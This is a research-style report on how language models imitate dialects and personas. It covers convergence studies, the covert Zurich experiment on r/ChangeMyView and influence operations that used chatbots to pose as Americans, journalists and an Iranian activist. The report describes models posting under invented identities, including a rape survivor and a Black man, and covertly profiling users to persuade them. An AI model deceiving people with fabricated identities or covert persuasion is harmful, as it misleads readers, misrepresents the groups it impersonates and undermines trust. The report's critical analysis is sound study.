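Comparing averages can reveal caricature that exaggerates the difference between groups. One measure divides the difference between the model's texts for two groups by the difference between the groups' real texts. A ratio of 1 means that the two differences match, 0 means that the model's texts for the two groups don't differ, and a negative ratio means that the model's difference runs in the wrong direction. In an invented example, words average 4.2 letters in real lower-status posts and 4.3 in higher-status ones, while the model's averages are 4.0 and 4.5. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so the model's difference is five times the real one.

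Averages can completely miss caricature that removes the variety within a group. For example, an analyst might count the uses of "were" for "was", as in "he were late", in 100 long forum posts by 100 people from Northern England and in 100 posts by a model imitating them.

| | Real posts | Model's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total uses of the feature | 100 | 100 |
| Average per post | 1 | 1 |
| Posts containing the feature | 25 | 100 |
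| Uses in each post that contains it | 4 | 1 |

The average rate matches exactly, but every simulated writer uses the form, while three quarters of the real writers never do. None of the simulated writers uses it heavily, as some real ones do. The model has replaced a mixed population with a hundred identical, mildly Northern writers. If a quarter of real Northern posts contain the form, ten posts by ten different people would all contain it about once in a million times, whereas any ten of the model's posts always would.

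This error would not show up in rates per 10,000 sentences, like those that Dunlap and McCoy reported for African American English, or in Bassignana and colleagues' comparison of rates. *DiaLLM* reports the share of answers that contain a marker, but has no human share for comparison. A proper test needs both the rate and the share, measured in real and generated texts of the same genre and similar length.

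An evaluation should also count how often dialect features occur together. People who write "he were" may also be more likely to write "nowt", while their neighbours may use neither. An operator who knew that a quarter of posts contain "he were" could tell a model to include it in one post out of four. But to match the population, the operator would need similar figures for dozens of other features and for how people combine them.

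## Whether models adapt to the person they are talking to

In a conversation, unlike in a forum post, each message has to respond to what someone else has just written. People also shift slightly toward the other person's style as they talk, though only in some respects. An impersonator can therefore fail by ignoring the other person's style or by copying it more closely than a real partner would.

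Speakers adapt their wording to each other only slightly in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. On average, 76% of the words in a reply do not occur in the turn before it, compared with 79% for lines picked at random from the collection. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) calculated these figures in *Do language models accommodate their users?* and tested whether language models adapt by a similar amount.

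### A model in place of one speaker

The experiment had four steps:

1. Give a model the first five turns of an existing conversation between two people.
2. Have the model write the sixth turn in place of the second speaker, then the eighth, the tenth and so on. The other speaker's turns stay as they were.
3. Measure how closely each reply matches the turn before it.
4. Do the same for the reply the person really gave, and for a random line from the same collection.

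The researchers used 707 conversations from DailyDialog, 1,000 from film scripts and 1,000 from interviews on NPR, the American public radio network. Each of the 16 models wrote 10,766 replies. The models were Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They formed eight pairs, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests as a chatbot does.

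The researchers compared the two turns on length, use of nine classes of function word, shared names, and the proportion of words in the reply that were new. They scored length and function words with the language style matching formula, in which 1 is a perfect match.

Length is the feature in this invented exchange from Akron. A neighbour asks, "Did the city ever come back and fix your devil strip?" (11 words). The resident's real answer is "Nope, still a big hole out there" (7 words). The model's answer is "No, the city never came back to fix my devil strip" (11 words), and the random line is "Thanks, see you Sunday" (4 words).

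- Resident: 1 − |11 − 7| ÷ (11 + 7) = 0.78
- Model: 1 − |11 − 11| ÷ (11 + 11) = 1
- Random line: 1 − |11 − 4| ÷ (11 + 4) = 0.53

The resident's answer is closer to the question in length than the random line is, which counts as convergence. The model scores higher than the resident, so it overshoots. It also repeats six of the neighbour's words, while the resident repeats none. The resident might just as easily have answered "Nope" and scored 0.17, so a single exchange means little. The researchers therefore averaged over thousands of replies.

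### Where the models overshoot

The table shows the averages for DailyDialog, with the range across models.

| Writer of the reply | Function-word score | Overlap in names | New words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random line | 0.50 | under 0.1% | 79% |
| The real speaker | 0.54 | 1.5% | 76% |
| Base models | 0.57–0.58 | 1.4–2.2% | 66–69% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 3 | 0.53–0.55 | 3.7–5.1% | 71–73% |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.49–0.57 | 5.2–6.7% | 70–76% |

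Base models echo the other speaker's words far more than people do. Instruction-tuned models echo words at a rate closer to people's, but they repeat names two and a half to nearly five times as much as people do. Across all three collections, the models used significantly fewer new words than the real speaker in 79% of the 48 model-collection pairs, and repeated significantly more names in 35%.

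The models also sometimes adapted too little. In the radio interviews, the overlap in names was 26% for the real speakers but 11% to 14% for the base models. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model matched the function words in DailyDialog less well than random lines did.

The published scores for length are less reliable. Each model's score for the radio interviews matches its score for the film scripts to five decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error.

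Some of the apparent convergence on function words comes from leaving words out. Two turns that both lack a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", count as a match, so a model that seldom uses quantifiers will match most turns. The largest base Llama model underused them about as often after a turn that contained one as after a turn that did not. Instruction-tuned models overused conjunctions. After a shop assistant gave directions to a shelf, the largest base Gemma model wrote "Thank you", while its instruction-tuned version wrote "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?"

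Larger models tended to converge slightly less, but none of the trends was statistically significant. Each comparison included only eight models, so the experiment could have detected only a very strong effect of model size.

People's turns resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and the models reproduced this pattern on most measures. Names were the main exception, because the models mostly repeated those in the latest message. The result most relevant to persona mimicry is that the models apparently picked up some of the style of the person they replaced from only two earlier turns.

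### Adaptation or coincidence

A reply can resemble the previous turn without being a reaction to it. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) examined this possibility by reanalysing the grammar of the DailyDialog replies. A program broke each turn into rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun", and checked which rules recurred in the reply. Eberstadt also compared each model's reply with an unrelated turn from another conversation. For all 16 models, the replies shared more rules with the real previous turn than with the unrelated one, so the overlap was not just coincidence, although a shared topic may explain part of it.

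The instruction-tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the rules in the previous turn, compared with 14% to 17% for the base models. Every one of them reused more than the real speaker. But their replies also used more grammatical rules, and a reply that uses many rules will share some with almost any sentence. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, instruction-tuned models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a rule than base models. Five of the eight instruction-tuned models still had modestly higher odds than the real speakers, and the other three did not differ detectably from them. The base models had at least twice the real speakers' odds.

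Much of the grammatical overshoot in chatbots therefore seems to come from overly long replies. If so, an operator could reduce it by asking for shorter ones, though neither study tested this.

In a 2025 study cited by Blevins and colleagues, Kandra, Demberg and Koller found that the grammar of two GPT-4o agents converged as they talked to each other. The measure was symmetrical, so it could not show how much each agent's grammar changed. The study also had no human reply at the same point in the conversation for comparison.

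### Conversations with real users

People talking to a chatbot can respond to what it writes, unlike in DailyDialog, where the turns are fixed. Durandard and colleagues calculated language style matching for tens of thousands of these chatbot conversations in English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 0.68 in the WildChat collection, and the averages for 25 models in the LMSYS collection ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. All are far below the 0.83 to 0.94 usual between people. Larger models did not score higher, and scores did not rise as the conversations went on.

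Durandard and colleagues then tried to raise the scores of Llama 3 8B. Explaining the formula to the model and asking for the highest score raised its average only from 0.64 to 0.67. A program that adjusted the model's word choices as it wrote raised the average to 0.71. Before each word, the program compared the model's use of each kind of function word with a target, then made underused kinds more probable and overused kinds less so. Someone running a downloaded model can therefore strengthen its style matching without retraining it, although 0.71 is still low.

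These low scores seem to contradict a later study of the same WildChat logs. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT adapted to its users more than they adapted to it, and more than people adapt to each other. The study covered eight languages and measured each side separately:

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the previous turn has it) − P(reply has the feature)

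| English conversations | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users toward ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

The score for nouns is weak evidence about style, because an answer to a question about a contract will naturally contain the word "contract". Function words are better evidence. ChatGPT's average score for them was about two to three times the users' in every language, with no consistent change during a conversation.

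Durandard and colleagues measured how similar the two sides' language was overall, while Blevins measured whether a feature in one message made it more likely in the reply. A model can score low on the first measure and high on the second. Suppose a user includes a negation in 3 of every 10 messages. The model includes one in 9 of 10 replies to those messages and in 6 of 10 replies to the rest, or 69% of all its replies. Its convergence score is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21, almost exactly ChatGPT's measured score for negation. But the model uses negation in more than twice as many messages as the user does, so the two do not sound alike.

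The choice of human baseline matters too. Durandard and colleagues compared chatbot logs with the usual range for human conversation, but a request for an essay and the resulting essay are bound to differ in style. Blevins and colleagues compared each model with a person replying to the same message, which is closer to the task of impersonation.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, tested whether the two parties' sentences gradually became closer in complexity during a conversation. They divided each conversation into eight parts, checked whether the gap between the parties narrowed, and repeated the check after shuffling the turns. When one person explained a board game to another, the gap narrowed in 76% of conversations on the main measure, compared with 48% after shuffling. In English chatbot logs, it narrowed in 41%, compared with 47%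 after shuffling.

Four of the five human collections showed convergence on at least one of four measures, although the evidence for one of these collections was weak. The chatbot logs did not show convergence on any of the four, but did on a combined measure, which can, for example, match a change in one party's sentence length with a change in the depth of the other's grammar. Only one human collection showed convergence on that combined measure.

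A classifier based on these patterns separated human conversations from chatbot logs with 96% accuracy, but a baseline that mainly reflected conversation length was just as accurate. The human conversations were also everyday talk, while the logs were people's exchanges with a chatbot. The result therefore does not show that the method would detect a model posing as a neighbour.

### Users from different countries

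Chang and Wang (2025) asked in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* whether adaptation depends on where the user comes from. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They calculated style matching for 112 word categories and grouped users by their birth country's scores on six cultural scales, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

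Only acceptance of hierarchy was significantly related to the degree of matching, and only for words of obligation such as "must" and "need". Matching on these words was higher for users from more hierarchical countries.

To find out who adapted to whom, Chang and Wang tested whether one party's use of a category helped predict the other's use of it in the next turn. Users' language predicted the models' in 47% to 81% of categories, depending on the group of countries, while the models' language predicted users' in 18% to 46%. The models appeared to adapt in 72% of categories for users from the most individualistic countries and 64% for those from the least individualistic. However, such tests detect more effects with more conversations, so differences between groups could partly reflect how many conversations each group had.

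Chang and Wang, unlike Durandard and colleagues, also report that style matching increased during conversations. They cite the fact that it rose faster than average in 58 of the 98 categories whose trend differed significantly from the average. But some categories would be above average even if the average itself did not rise, so the evidence that models become more like their users over time is weak.

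None of this shows that the models adopted a country's English. A model could match a Nigerian user's rate of "must" without using any form specific to Nigeria.

### Why dialect can disappear while style converges

The strong convergence in some of these studies seems to conflict with the finding that models barely adopt a speaker's dialect. One likely reason is that the studies count different things. If someone writes "He don't want nothing" and a chatbot answers "So he doesn't want anything", the reply would count as convergence on pronouns and negation, even though it drops both dialect features. Eberstadt's grammar rules are also poorly suited to detecting dialect, because they came from DailyDialog, which contains material for learners of standard English.

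Training may also contribute, because reward models that give dialect lower scores may still favour replies that match the user's topic and tone. In all eight of Eberstadt's pairs, the instruction-tuned model's replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than the base model's, but shared vocabulary showed no such pattern. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026), an analysis of 148,484 AI conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, likewise found that meaning converged in about 77% and linguistic style diverged in about 57%.

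This explanation is an interpretation, because none of these studies measured dialect and function words in the same replies. An experiment could do so with the eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models:

1. Take real conversations between speakers of a dialect and stop each one before a reply.
2. Prepare a second version in standard English, with the same content and as nearly as possible the same length.
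3. Have each model continue both versions, and keep the real speaker's reply for comparison.
4. Count dialect features and function words in every reply. The effect of the dialect is the rate of a feature after the dialect version minus its rate after the standard one.

If chatbot training suppresses dialect, base models should adopt more of it than their instruction-tuned versions, even when both match function words equally well. If the models learned too little dialect to begin with, both versions should fail to adopt it. Repeating the test with an explicit request for dialect would help show whether the models can't produce it or just don't by default. Some developers publish a version of a model after each stage of training, so testing each version could show where the dialect disappears.

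### Keeping a persona in a long conversation

A persona has to adapt to the other speaker without losing its own identity. Someone posing as an Akron retiree might relax into a Londoner's joking tone, but should not start writing "colour" and "pavement" because the Londoner does. No study described here asked a model to keep up a regional or social persona while measuring how far its language moved toward the other speaker's. In the experiment by Blevins and colleagues, replies stopped after about 40 words or parts of words, and the other speaker could not react to anything odd. In the chatbot logs, users mostly knew they were talking to a machine.

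We therefore don't know whether a persona would remain convincing in a long conversation with an insider. Convergence could even help the imitator, because a model can pick up "devil strip" from a real resident's message and use it correctly afterward. Insiders learn little from a model's use of local words if they used those words first.

A better test would add an hour-long chat to the switch experiment used with police trainees. The insider would avoid local expressions at first, then later use an invented one as if everyone in Akron knew it. A real resident would probably ask what it meant, but a model that adapts too readily to the other speaker might repeat it. Researchers could also count the persona's dialect features every ten minutes and compare any drift with that of a real resident talking to the same insider.

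## The covert Reddit experiment with invented identities

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million members. Unlike the people who judged imitations in the studies above, the forum's users did not know that they were taking part in research. The team told them only after the experiment was over. The comments' supposed writers included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

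On r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind, even partly, awards the persuasive commenter a "delta". Deltas are public, so the team could count how often its comments succeeded. The team described the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous extended abstract.

### From post to comment

The team automated most of the work:

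1. Filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet excluded posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. Assign. A program randomly put each remaining post into one of three conditions, called generic, personalised and community-aligned.
3. Profile. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
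4. Draft. Models wrote 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised ones. A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, wrote the community-aligned ones.
5. Rank. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. Post. The winning reply went up after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

A member of the team also reviewed every comment for harmful content.

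None of the three conditions assigned an identity to the commenter. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes a planned prompt that barred the model from lying about facts and real events but allowed it to "make up a persona" and share past experiences. One account invented a Hispanic wife, her parents from El Salvador and the year her father received amnesty.

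To profile readers, the researchers instructed the model to look for regional slang as a clue to location and non-English phrases as a clue to ethnicity. Their prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, also included the false claim that the users had consented.

### How often the comments changed a view

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
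|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The team had commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. Munger objects in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the deleted posts may have been the ones where the comments failed, and that this could explain the whole effect. For the two best conditions, that explanation seems unlikely. If deletions were spread evenly and no deleted post would have produced a delta, the three rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. The rate also appears lower in the final totals than in the table. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025), the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about one for every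 13.

The personalised and generic rates are only about a percentage point apart, so knowing the poster's likely age or ethnicity made no detectable difference. The community-aligned comments did worst of the three, even though the model that wrote them was trained on the forum's successful comments. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap as large as the one between 9% and 17% would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

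Sounding like a regular member of the forum may have contributed little to persuasion. The comparison does not isolate style, though, because this condition used one fine-tuned model while the others used three ordinary ones. The team also did not report how closely any of the comments resembled the forum's usual writing. Fine-tuning on users' comments may have made the replies less informative, which could matter a good deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more than champion debaters did, and traced the advantage to the amount of information the AI systems supplied. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

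The 3% rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to what a determined person could achieve. It includes hasty replies as well as careful ones, while each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. Munger points out that few users would put in as much effort. Willison adds that the models could invent personal stories, so the experiment may have compared commenters who make things up with commenters who mostly don't, regardless of whether they are human or AI.

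The team's comparison with individual users partly addresses the effort problem. Among experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, only about 2% had a higher success rate than the personalised comments. These users had presumably learned what works in the forum, but they did not have 16 drafts to choose from and were not allowed to invent a personal history.

A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. Someone may award one for a single good point, and everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked for counterarguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people had not asked for. Kalla gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard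 deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Although the chatbot hid its aim and the Zurich team hid who was writing, the result suggests that a false persona might achieve much less among people who had not invited an argument.

### Claiming an identity and sounding like it

After the experiment became public, the forum's moderators released an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify the archive's 1,532 comments. About 43% claimed an identity in the first person, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Only 4% cited formal training or professional expertise. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

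The 43% figure combines demographic identities with professions and experiences, such as being a lawyer or a veteran. Many of these have no dialect of their own. To pose as a surrogate mother, another of the personas, a model needs a plausible story about surrogacy but doesn't have to imitate a distinct dialect.

A Black American persona has an associated dialect, but the model apparently made little use of it. The account genevievestrome wrote "as a Black man" that algorithms and media corporations had "viralized" Black Lives Matter. The passages that 404 Media quoted contain none of the five features of African American English that De Timmerman and colleagues counted. Speakers of the dialect often use none of these features either, so their absence doesn't make the comment a bad imitation. But readers' only evidence that the writer was Black was the writer's own claim and perhaps the opinions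 in the comment.

The supposed rape survivor had a more distinctive voice. The longer text that 404 Media published includes "lol", "uhhh" and a smiley, along with the ages of the two people and how others reacted at the time. The informality makes the writer sound like a person typing on Reddit, but only the story identifies him as a survivor.

These examples used a stated identity and some invented experience instead of dialect imitation. This is much easier than the tasks in the laboratory tests. A model that can't reproduce a Northern English speaker's grammar can still write "as a Northerner", and readers of one short comment may have no reason to doubt it. The false identity may also give an argument more weight. For example, criticism of Black Lives Matter can seem more credible from a Black man than from an anonymous stranger, whatever grammar he uses.

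The experiment does not show whether the invented identities helped win deltas, because the team did not assign them at random. The model could fit the persona to the topic, as when it posed as a survivor in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Comments with and without an identity would therefore also differ in topic, and perhaps in how open the posters they answered were to persuasion.

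An experiment with consenting readers could separate the effect of the claimed identity from that of the dialect. Researchers could, for example, write four versions of the invented Akron comment, with or without "as a senior on a pension" and with either "needs fixed" or "needs to be fixed". They could then assign the versions to readers at random and compare how authentic and how persuasive readers find each one.

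### Did anyone suspect?

The Zurich team reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and took this as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities. But nobody asked readers how authentic the supposed survivor or counsellor sounded, and users had reasons to keep any suspicions to themselves. When the moderators announced the experiment in a forum post, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they had to explain that one of the forum's rules did not stop people from discussing these fake accounts. In an ordinary thread, a suspicious reader might have worried about breaking that rule.

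The team also planned to delete any comment that explicitly mentioned being AI-generated and to discard the post from the study, according to a passage of its analysis plan that Munger quotes.

The team started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from everyone else, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Reddit's spam filters may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour and not to their writing, so this isn't evidence that the style was unconvincing. The 13 remaining accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averages 7,000, so most users would rarely have seen one, let alone enough of them to notice a pattern.

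Readers could probably have noticed a pattern in the comments. Half of the archived comments were between 200 and 256 words long. Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly all of them appealed to some kind of authority, such as a study or the writer's own experience, while earlier research on the forum found that most human counterarguments made no such appeal. The human comments came from other threads, so topic may explain some of the difference. Still, the uniformity of the archived comments resembles the flattening found in sets of generated personas.

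Alpert and Adams (2025) note in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the team did not control for bots among the forum's users, so some of the comments may have persuaded other language models.

### Objections and responses

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. They objected that users had not consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and said they would have refused permission if asked. They also said that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics committee again.

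Some critics considered the false identities a separate wrong. One moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that accounts claiming to be a Black man or a sexual assault survivor broke Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the experiment had also wronged the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated, by misrepresenting them. That objection applies even to comments without dialect, since an invented Black man's opinions can mislead readers about what Black people think.

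The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. They argued that people who know about an experiment, and are often paid to take part, do not behave like people facing a real manipulator. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users without their consent.

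The researchers' argument partly justifies testing persuasion on unsuspecting readers, because a downloaded discussion cannot show how a real poster would respond to a new comment. It is a much weaker defence of the invented identities, because the team exposed users to made-up stories of rape without being able to learn what those stories added to the comments' persuasiveness.

The university's ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The committee later promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities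 before such experiments.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By 30 April, the researchers had decided not to publish their results. The archived comments are not labeled by condition or model, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not check whether invented identities were more common in the two conditions that earned the most deltas.

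## Influence operations that pose as locals

The comments in the Zurich experiment mostly stated an identity without using its dialect. Influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Their operators must also choose between stating an identity and imitating its dialect, and they often write in a foreign language. In 2026, investigators exposed several operations whose operators had posed as American voters, Western journalists or independent researchers, but few of these operations depended on sounding like a particular group.

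### Accounts posing as American voters

Spamouflage is a Chinese state-linked network whose tactics resemble spam. Before the 2024 presidential election, the research company Graphika found 15 of its accounts on X and one on TikTok that claimed to belong to US citizens or US-focused activists (*The #Americans*, 2024). The personas could be inconsistent. An account called Harlan gave his age as 29 and a few months later claimed to be 31 and from Florida, Fortune (2024) reported. Yet one of the TikTok account's videos reached 1.5 million views, according to Michigan Public (2024).

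In October 2026, the second instalment of Graphika's *The #Americans* described three sets of accounts on X that were active before the midterm elections:

- SpeedySMM, with 13,700 followers, had posted divisive political content since June 2025, including attacks on Democratic leaders. It replaced an earlier account that is no longer on X.
- "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers, was promoted by four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity. One of these supposed Trump supporters had previously concentrated on the war in Gaza.
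- Coolture, a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, had been dormant from 2022 to 2024. Its new operators, who had probably bought or hijacked it, posted for and against Trump and in support of the American Communist Party.

These identities were mainly political. A conservative American can come from any region and write in standard English, so the operators needed the right opinions more than a dialect. They did not keep those opinions consistent.

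All three sets contained full-width punctuation, such as commas as wide as a Chinese character, which a Chinese-language keyboard can produce. A language model is unlikely to punctuate English this way, so people probably typed at least some of the posts. The only use of AI among Graphika's key findings is one generated video criticising the democratic process. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can pose as an American voter.

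The punctuation alone was not enough to identify the operators, because a Chinese American in Ohio might use the same kind of keyboard. Graphika also relied on the accounts' histories, which in two of the sets included typical Spamouflage activity, such as attacks on the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui.

Most of the engagement came from other accounts in the same network, although SpeedySMM regularly attracted real users too. Meta had noticed the same problem in 2023, writing that Spamouflage struggled to get beyond its own "(fake) echo chamber" (quoted in Lawfare). Coolture's large following is weak evidence about its new persona, because many of those people had presumably followed it when it was a page about Philippine culture.

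A picture may attract more followers than text that imitates a local well. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) reports that an Instagram account showing an AI-generated female soldier beside Trump gained nearly a million followers before it was suspended. Some of those followers may have known she was not real.

### What ChatGPT wrote for operators in China

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to write, which published posts do not reveal. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI did not name the model versions the accounts used.

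The first group probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Its members prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write short comments, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. ChatGPT also made images, and the operators posted the comments and images with links to genuine news stories. The complaint was already common among Americans, so the operators did not have to invent a local grievance.

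Some of the posts carried the hashtag #datacentersuccess, which a household angry about its electricity bill would be unlikely to use. The mistake is about what the supposed writer wanted to say, not about dialect.

The same operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. In that role, they encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to criticise the country. A Chinese operator presumably has less to imitate when posing as a Chinese immigrant than when posing as a retiree from Akron.

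The second group asked for comments about tariffs and technology, often in bulk, and specified a short maximum length and a colloquial tone. OpenAI does not mention either group requesting a regional or ethnic dialect. A connected network on X posed as ChatGPT users whose data had been stolen, but OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts.

Most of the posts OpenAI found from the second group received little or no visible engagement. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads. A rating of 1 means the operation stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. The low ratings do not show that the comments were unconvincing, because a comment that almost nobody sees has little chance to convince anyone.

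### Invented institutions and journalists

Someone posing as a scholar or journalist usually doesn't need to imitate a dialect. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators had ChatGPT write social media posts and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

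The institute relied on other people's names and work for its authority. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copied. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list also included at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

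Brandt notes that AI let the operators avoid the language mistakes that had exposed earlier campaigns. Such mistakes still appeared in text that ChatGPT had not written. One article on the website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. A related Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet had the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy" in its profile.

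ChatGPT therefore helped the disguise mainly by removing signs that the writer was foreign, which is easier than adding signs of a particular group. De Timmerman and colleagues found that models used too little dialect when they continued conversations in African American English, but the same preference for standard English helps someone posing as a think tank.

A second Russian operation used ChatGPT even less for writing in character. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, named it Dark Clark. Its operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, a supposed platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, employees in Latin America produced much of the published research, apparently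 without knowing they were working for Russians. Because these employees were local, the operation did not need ChatGPT to imitate locals for that work.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, along with some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In those reports, they claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event and that a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the story. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value.

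Writing mattered more to the Iranian operation in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to compare drafts with each outlet's submission guidelines, suggest revisions, write emails to editors and write a professional biography for the persona "Michael Harrison".

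*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", another of the seven, reached a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher thought the column suited his readers and did not check who Hoskins was, because it came from an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. An editor who searched for one of these names might have found earlier articles and several social media profiles.

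Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the Iranians' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The Florida case suggests that a trusted supplier also mattered. Editors might have rejected clumsy prose from any source, but they would perhaps have asked more questions about good prose from a stranger. Nobody can separate the effect of the language from that of the supplier, because the number of published articles does not show how many pitches editors rejected.

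Editing the text could not hide some signs that the identities were fake. X, Facebook and other sites display some information about where an account operates, and Mina reports that Hoskins's accounts showed activity from Iran. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, yet the operation's articles continued to appear for months.

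The Iranian operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, but the comments attracted few views or replies. The table shows OpenAI's ratings of these comments and the other activity, including ratings reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Activity | Main route to an audience | Breakout rating |
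|---|---|---|
| Two China-linked campaigns | Comments and images from fake accounts | 1 and 2 |
| Iranian comments | Fake accounts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Fake institute, social media and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian articles | Established outlets | 4 |
| Russian front research centre | Front organisation, forgeries and press coverage | 5 |

The Iranian results are the most informative comparison because the same group used the same chatbot to write both articles and comments. Its articles spread further than its comments. Part of the gap comes from the rating scale, since publication by an established outlet raises the rating even if few people read the article. But some of these outlets had large audiences. One had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*.

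One case did depend heavily on style. Mina, citing an investigation by Anthropic, reports that an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator used the output in conversations with people who did not know they were dealing with an impersonation. Shi and colleagues gave models excerpts of at most 38 messages when prompting them to imitate acquaintances, so the models' low success rates may understate what an operator with thousands of posts can achieve.

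### Fake Americans before language models

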